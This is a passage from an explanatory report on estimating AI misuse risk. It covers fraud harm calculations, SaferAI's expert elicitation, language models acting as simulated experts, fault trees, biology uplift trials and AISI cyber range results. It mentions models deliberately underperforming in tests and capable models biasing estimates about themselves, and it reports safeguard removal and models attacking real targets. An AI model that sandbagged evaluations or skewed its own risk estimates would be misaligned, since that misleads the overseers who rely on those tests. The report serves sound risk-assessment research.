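| Groups attempting the fraud | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 |
| Probability of reaching a suitable victim | 0.20 | 0.30 |
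| Probability that the victim agrees to pay | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability that the bank does not stop the payment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average loss per successful fraud | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected successful frauds per year | 100 | 450 |
| Expected yearly harm | $4 million | $18 million |

The model's contribution is $14 million a year. No input rose by more than 60 percent, but the increases multiply, so the total is four and a half times as large. An assessor who tested only whether the model made criminals more persuasive would find the rise from 0.10 to 0.15, leave everything else at the baseline, and put the contribution at $2 million. The table also shows where a defence might work. If banks stopped three quarters of the payments instead of half, the yearly harm with the AI model would fall to $9 million without any change to the model.

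This way of defining the contribution works less well when a model might cause harm by escaping its developer's control. Murray and colleagues note that this scenario has no baseline, because without the model there is nothing to escape.

The last step is to compare the result with a limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, so they compare a test result with a level of ability without calculating the harm.

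An assessor who has calculated the expected harm may still be unable to compare it with the limits in the law. The $18 million in the example comes from 450 frauds of $40,000 each, all far smaller than the billion-dollar incident in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single $18 billion attack has the same expected harm, but that attack would be eighteen times the threshold. For critical harms, therefore, an assessor needs to know how likely each size of loss is, as well as the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak on this point, and they recommend modelling rare disasters separately. Their experts give ranges for the average value of each input, not for the worst cases, so the method probably underestimates the total where rare disasters account for much of the harm.

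### How disagreement multiplies

Suppose one expert accepts the figures in the right-hand column of the table, and a second thinks four of them should be three times as high: 750 groups, 240 attempts each, a 45 percent chance that the victim agrees to pay, and an average loss of $120,000. None of these looks absurd next to the first expert's figure. But the second expert's estimate of yearly harm is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as high, or about $1.46 billion instead of $18 million.

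The direction of the differences matters as much as their size. If the second expert were three times higher on two inputs and three times lower on the other two, the differences would cancel and both experts would arrive at $18 million, despite disagreeing on all four inputs. If chance alone decided who was higher on each input, their results would differ by a factor of 81 one time in eight, by a factor of 9 four times in eight, and not at all the other three times. But someone who thinks that AI models are very useful to criminals at one step is likely to think so at the next, so experts will differ by a factor of 81 more often than one time in eight.

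Experts can disagree more about quantities than about probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of criminal groups or the size of a loss has no obvious ceiling. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI on one type of ransomware attack. Their answers varied much more on quantities than on probabilities. They also varied more as the experts considered more capable AI models, which are the ones developers and regulators have most reason to worry about.

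Breaking a risk into steps exposes this disagreement rather than creating it. Two people who call a danger "moderate" and "severe" may disagree just as much, but they can't find out why. If they write down their inputs, they can see that they differ over the number of groups, for instance, and look for police records that might settle it.

### SaferAI's method

The ransomware estimates come from one of the first systematic attempts to apply this kind of calculation to AI, by the research organisation SaferAI. The team began with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The example lists in its methodology yield 560 combinations. The team kept nine for the cyber study, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the best-resourced states.

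The team chose the nine scenarios by favouring attacks that had been common in the past, removing unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and keeping only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The study's headline result is that the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine. Because the team had left out scenarios where it expected AI to help little, this result does not show that AI helps with seven ninths of all cyberattacks.

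For the baseline, SaferAI used crime statistics, company reports and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer, and he might have missed subtler errors.

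The second column of the calculation is harder, because nobody has statistics on what criminals will do with a new AI model. SaferAI linked each input to an indicator, usually the score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. It used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve everything up to a particular task but would usually fail at anything harder. The experts then estimated the input for attackers who had that model. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), gives the example of an expert who learns that a model can solve one Cybench task and raises the probability of success at one step of an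 attack by 5 percent.

After experts have answered for about five levels of difficulty, the team can draw a curve through their answers. An assessor can then use a new model's benchmark score to read an estimate off the curve, without consulting the experts again. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the benchmark tracks the ability that the step requires. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so it had to use hacking benchmarks for those steps too and assume that models better at hacking would be correspondingly better at deception. Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models solve nearly every task, because the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

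SaferAI collected the experts' answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of expert elicitation, which is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgments. Each expert first works alone and, for every input, gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group, while superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) probe the arguments. Afterwards each expert revises their estimates privately, and the organisers combine these revised estimates. Working alone first prevents a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point, and naming the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

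Assessors combine the inputs using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from an expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates are multiplied together and the final range reflects their combined effect. Mixing experts within a draw would average out much of their disagreement.

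The team did not find that AI consistently helped amateurs more than professionals, or that any one part of the formula accounted for most of the increase. It advised against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the spread of opinion is only one reason. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full use of an AI model's dangerous abilities, as if its safeguards did not work, which pushes the estimates up. The nine scenarios cover a small part of all possible attacks, which pushes any total down. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, either because they put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if anyone modelled it.

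### Language models in place of experts

Experts needed up to a month of part-time work to complete their estimates for one of SaferAI's nine risk models, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well enough to take part. For the other risk models, the team obtained its estimates of AI's effect from a language model instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

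In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this idea in more depth. In the Delphi method, from which the IDEA protocol derives, experts make estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz used language models in every role. In one experiment, the simulated experts predicted an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given descriptions of the other systems and their scores. The two frontier models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the benchmark. Guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two of the three benchmarks appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

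This is good evidence that language models can estimate a missing score from a set of similar scores, but weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware, for which they have no such set. On questions of that kind, Lorenz and Fritz could compare the models' estimates only with those of people. They used the five questions from SaferAI's pilot, which two separate panels of experts had answered. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by 5 percentage points on average, but the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. A model that agrees closely with one panel must therefore disagree with the other, and nobody knows which panel was right.

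In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for quantities. SaferAI found that its language model gave lower estimates of total harm than the human experts did, and that the gap was wider for harder benchmark tasks. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the elicitation and found that, for the more capable AI systems, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a larger increase in attackers and attacks than the humans did, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the humans'. The direction of the error seems to depend on which language model is used. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Fritz co-wrote both.

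One of the ransomware questions shows both a risk and an advantage of using simulated experts. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. If an assessor had multiplied that figure by the payment rate again, the estimated harm would have been less than a third of the correct figure. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6 percent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to correct one ambiguous question would have been much harder.

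A panel of simulated experts played by one language model is also less varied than it looks. Five characters played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points before they exchanged views and 0.5 points afterwards. When different models played the same character, they differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 points afterwards. The narrow spread of a single-model panel's final answers is therefore a poor guide to the estimate's uncertainty. In the benchmark experiment, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases.

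Critics mainly object that the method is circular, because it uses language models to assess language models. If language models share a blind spot about what language models can do, a simulated panel will have it too, and adding more simulated experts will not correct it. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might recognise what their estimates are for and bias them. They do not think these problems rule out the method, given how scarce human experts are, but they want it combined with human oversight and tested against outside evidence. A simulated panel seems most useful for finding ambiguous questions and seeing which inputs matter. A developer would have trouble convincing others with an estimate from its own model if that model's release depended on the estimate.

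### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

The practice of calculating a disaster's probability from the probabilities of the failures that lead to it comes largely from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Where branches join at an AND connection, everything below it must fail, so engineers multiply the probabilities. At an OR connection, any one failure is enough. If either of two independent faults would cause a leak, and their probabilities are 30 and 20 percent, the chance of a leak is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent.

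The method requires engineers to list the possible failures in advance. The calculated probability leaves out any route to disaster that is missing from the tree, however likely that route is. This is manageable for a reactor, because the plant has a known set of pumps, valves and power supplies, each with a record of breakdowns. A frontier model has many uses and can change after testing, so nobody could write a similar list of the ways it might help someone do harm.

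Statisticians can account for routes to harm they have not modelled by adding a "leak" term, an extra probability that covers them all. Murray and colleagues describe the term as important but set it to zero for simplicity. Zero is certainly too low, though it is hard to see what other number they could have justified.

Simple fault trees also treat failures as independent unless the engineer adds a shared cause. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a new AI model is skilled enough to help with them. If it is, each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it is not, 10 percent. The chance that all four steps succeed is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33 percent, because a skilled model makes all of them easier at once. If the assessor treated the steps as independent, they would multiply together each step's overall chance of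 50 percent and get only about 6 percent.

A Bayesian network is designed to handle such links. It is a diagram in which each circle represents something uncertain, such as the model's skill or the success of a step, and arrows show which circles affect which others. For each circle, the assessor states how likely each outcome is, given the outcomes of the circles that point to it. New evidence, such as a test showing that the model is good at one step, can then raise the network's estimates for related steps too.

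These methods overlap in practice. SaferAI places small fault trees inside a Bayesian network, although it leaves out many possible links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. Jackson and colleagues contrast SaferAI's work with a proposal that some of them had published earlier in 2026. SaferAI follows particular attacks in detail and estimates their cost in dollars. The earlier proposal uses a Bayesian network to represent a whole system of attackers, AI abilities and defences. It then calculates the probability that the danger has crossed a limit at which a regulator would act, for instance by requiring an audit or pausing a release.

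That is closer to the decision a regulator has to make, but the number of probabilities the network needs grows quickly. Unless the assessor simplifies, a circle with ten yes-or-no influences needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, which is more than experts can sensibly estimate. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops. An assessor can use one to show that better defences make attacks less successful, or that successful attacks lead companies to improve their defences, but needs a more elaborate network to show both.

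### Coverage, evidence and validation

Jackson and colleagues based their account partly on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. The workshop left some basic problems unsolved, including how to tell objectively when a set of scenarios is large enough. Any set leaves something out, so many existing risk models in effect give only a lower bound on the harm. A lower bound can still help a company decide which of two defences to pay for, but it is much less useful for showing that an AI model is safe, which requires some confidence that the harm will not exceed a certain level.

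More detail would not necessarily help. Some participants doubted that the available data justified complicated risk models, whose results can look precise while depending on guesses. They preferred using several risk models built on different assumptions. Estimates of yearly damage from two such models might differ by a factor of ten, but the same defence might still reduce the damage most in both. Most current risk models also treat both the attack and the defence as fixed. In the fraud example, banks would probably respond to a rise in AI-assisted fraud by improving their checks, so the probability of 0.50 would no longer hold by the end of the year.

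Every source of evidence had problems. The participants considered benchmarks better at showing that an ability exists than at showing how often people would use it or with what effect. Records of real incidents are incomplete and biased, and they rarely show what an AI system contributed. That contribution will become harder to measure as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because investigators will find fewer attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline. Expert judgment can fill these gaps, but experts base their opinions on the same benchmarks and incident reports. Relying on them too heavily may produce a credible-looking number that hides the shortage of evidence.

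Validating the risk models was the hardest problem. An insurer can check a model of flood damage against past floods, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against, and the aim is to prevent one. Workshop participants did not agree on what standard of proof would be good enough in the meantime. One partial check is to vary each input and see how much the conclusion changes. If it changes little, an error in that input matters less. A risk model can be stable under this check and still be wrong.

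A better check is to test individual steps with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with similar people who do not. Murray and colleagues propose registering their predictions before such studies, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards. In the fraud example, an uplift study might show whether the chance of persuading a victim rises from 0.10 to 0.15. It could not show whether the number of criminal groups would grow from 200 to 250, or whether each would make 80 attempts a year instead of 50, and those two increases together double the harm.

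## What have tests and trials shown about help with biological weapons?

Researchers have run more uplift studies in biology than on any other route to a critical harm, and the results vary greatly by type of task. On written questions about laboratory problems, AI models now outscore expert virologists. Novices working at a computer do several times better with a model than with the internet alone. But in the only large trial of hands-on lab work, novices with AI models completed the task no more often than novices without them.

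### The first trials

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics held that a chatbot could not give a would-be attacker anything that a search engine couldn't. Two studies from 2024 gave them some support. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people with different levels of expertise plan a biological attack on paper. Some could use one of two AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Plans written with one model were slightly worse than those written without AI, and plans written with the other were slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so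 the study measured how much the models helped with their safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* described a larger trial of a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, involving 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. With access to the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale. The students' answers scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. These gains were not statistically significant either. If they were real, the experts benefited more than the students, whereas the professional repairer in the washing-machine example had little to gain from a model's advice.

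### A test for virologists

Both studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, and later models did so well on existing biology tests that researchers needed harder ones. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed with expert virologists. It has 322 questions about failed experiments and how to fix them, a skill that people normally learn through practice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts of the test they answered. The latest models when the article appeared in 2026 scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own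 specialties in early 2025.

The experts' score of 22 percent is better than it looks, because the questions are hard to get right by guessing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question has between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would have one chance in 16 on the shortest questions and about one in a thousand on the longest. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

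A high score shows that a model can give good advice when an expert describes the problem in technical language. But a beginner may not know that an experiment has failed or which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. METR explains that when models did worse than experts on such tests, a company could cite the results to help rule out danger. Now that models do better than experts on most of them, the tests alone can no longer show whether a model is dangerous.

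### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI or from SecureBio, studied beginners using the models themselves. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one longer computing task, with or without the models. The study included eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and dated mostly from the first half of 2025.

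On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI models, compared with 22 percent for the experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, which is closer to 3.5 times as accurate.

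That is still a large effect, and it appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology design problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. Novices scored 58 percent on it without AI models and 53 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find it. If so, much of the models' help on such tasks is finding and sorting public information. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

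Novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25 percent with AI help, while a model alone scored 49 percent. The novices either did not ask for what they needed or overruled good answers. About half reported being unsure when different models gave conflicting answers.

Nearly 90 percent of the participants with access to AI models gave no indication of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues infer that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the participants were answering biology questions for a study. A safeguard that allows such questions might still block a request for help with a weapon.

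### Experts planning on paper

Anthropic has run similar comparisons with people who already know biology and published the results in its system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone on a written exercise about reconstructing a virus. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials in which a total of 33 PhD-level biologists worked out virology procedures and plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model earned an average of 64 percent of the available marks, against 37 percent for those without, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But Anthropic's assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

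A plan's score is a poor measure of its chance of success. When every step has to work, a plan with nine good steps and one fatal mistake earns most of the marks and still fails. In an earlier Anthropic trial with novices, in 2025, the highest-scoring plan contained errors that would have made it fail in practice. These trials do show that models improved the written work of people with real training, but they are the developer's tests of its own products, and no outside group has repeated them.

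### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence about physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques involved. About half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the outset, so a later difference is more likely to come from the models.

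Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

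The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, without the automatic filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Leaving out the filters was sensible for a safety study. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says capable people can already obtain models without working safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she reports that her team found several freely downloadable models comparable to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

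Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The result surprised many of the specialists who had made predictions about it.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. When the task was to keep human cells alive and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80 against 62.5 percent), but that result needs some caution because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Also, people who drop out of one group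 may differ from those who drop out of the other.

Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Someone who gets most of the way through a task in eight weeks might finish in twelve, so this partial progress could matter to an attacker with more time than the participants had.

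### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

A null result means that a trial found no significant difference. How much it shows depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability that the trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A small trial of a rare outcome has little power. For example, if a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 5 to 10 percent, a doctor who gives it to 20 patients will see two recoveries on average instead of one, but could easily see one or none.

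Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, but they expected far more people to succeed than did. They had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent for the internet group and 40.4 percent for the AI group. In fact, 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. They calculate that, with that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent.

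The confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate from 6.6 percent to less than 2 percent, or raising it to 17 percent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes in each group, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 percent, above the internet group's 6.6 percent.

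Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in the participants' skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, the range in which the true figure lies with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both no effect and some hindrance, but the researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw count slightly favored participants without AI help. The two results differ because the model also used data from the many people who completed only some of the tasks.

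They carried out this analysis after the fact to make up for the low success rates. Researchers who choose a method that late have more freedom to find a pattern, even without meaning to. But several alternative models gave similar overall estimates.

"AI models gave no significant help" and "AI models probably helped a little" are therefore both fair descriptions of the same trial. The trial did not show that the models were useless or safe, but it is strong evidence against a very large effect on these tasks in mid-2025. If access to a chatbot had turned most beginners into competent virologists, a group of 77 beginners would have been more than enough to show it.

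Hong and colleagues point out that the few earlier hands-on laboratory studies were short or had no more than ten participants. In one of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten people try to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI models did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant, and with ten participants only a very large effect could have reached significance. As in the larger trial, wrong advice from the models sometimes delayed people.

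### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and cannot easily get from a text. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require, and argues that people learn these from a mentor at their side. A second kind of tacit knowledge could be written down but seldom is. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, mentions the small decisions and repairs that never reach a scientific paper's methods section. A model can learn this second kind if experts write it down, and results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that models have learned a good deal of it.

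Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of past weapons programmes, has argued that lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, greater than lack of money or materials. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, and well-funded programmes have achieved much less than their sponsors hoped. If she is right, a chatbot that supplies more text does little to lower this barrier. Revill and Jefferson accept the importance of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, but think that information technology has already made it somewhat less important.

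Both sides can find support in the laboratory trial. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how the work is done. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Yet 55 percent of the internet group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, even though this is a standard example of a skill that students learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this result challenges the assumption that such work is hard for beginners.

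Participants had more trouble with a task that required them to join pieces of DNA. Part of that task, choosing which pieces to use, can be done at a computer and needs no manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where participants had failed. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to produce the right DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the lab work.

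The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested a selection of pieces that included the correct ones and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. Much of the failure occurred before manual skill mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of it to incorrect advice from the models.

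The 41 percent probably overstates how well beginners in general would do with the right pieces, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. But their account weakens the case for tacit knowledge as a lasting protection. Better models would help only a little with a lack of hands-on skill, but they would remove failures caused by wrong answers from the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio, where some of them work, also created the virology test and took part in the study of novices at a computer, so much of the evidence for a larger effect comes from one group of researchers.

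The need for tacit knowledge probably still provides some protection, but less reliably than the trial's main result suggests. The trial cannot show how much of this protection remained, because bad advice and inexperience both held participants back, and some participants faced both.

### What nobody has tested

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, although models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Nobody has published one with experts either. The lack of expert trials may matter more, because people with training start much closer to being able to do harm, and Anthropic's results suggest that models already improve their written plans. In METR's account of the laboratory trial, one of the trial's senior authors calls for researchers to begin piloting expert studies now. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, success is harder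 to define in original research than in an established procedure, and the work needs closer supervision because it could be dangerous.

The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. Guerra points out that an attacker would face technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout, and that the risk is very hard to test from end to end. Nobody could ethically run the complete experiment, so researchers have to infer the overall risk from tests of individual steps.

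The trial may also have underestimated what the models of 2025 could do for a determined person. Its results depended on both the models' ability and the participants' skill in using them, which varied widely. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40 percent never gave a model a picture of their work, although a picture might help diagnose a problem. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed the result.

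Further trials are limited more by staff than by money. METR puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark, but four people worked on little else for more than a year. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks that participants spent in the laboratory. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

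## What have cyber tests and the incidents of 2026 shown?

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological ones, because an AI model can carry out the whole attack itself. Testers can build a computer network, give a model access and see how far it gets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute also each disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations or people.

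### An attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must link many such steps together. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The model must extract sensitive data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

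In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

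Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between April and May precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 percent chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, their scores would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The scores also depend on how much computing AISI allows. Its limit was 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, so someone willing to spend more could probably get further.

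AISI has a longer record of results from its shorter tasks. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so plans based on the November estimate would have underestimated models' abilities within six months. AISI can't tell how far the two models exceeded the trends, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

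The main weakness of the ranges as tests is that they have no security staff watching for intruders and little defensive software. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

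As an invented example, suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. About 19 percent of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed, so a model that completes the undefended range six times in ten would succeed about 12 percent of the time. That is a large reduction, but the lower rate might still be enough for a criminal who could run the model against hundreds of companies.

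Later tests have only partly filled this gap. In July 2026 AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ranges that still had no active defenders. They trailed the best closed models by less than the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025, although this comparison did not cover the more recent jump in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, compares OpenAI's September model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evasion it scored 52 percent, against Sol's 51. Evasion matters most where defenders are watching, so the perfect scores probably overstate how much more dangerous Astra is to a well-defended company. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems,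 but did not conclude that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

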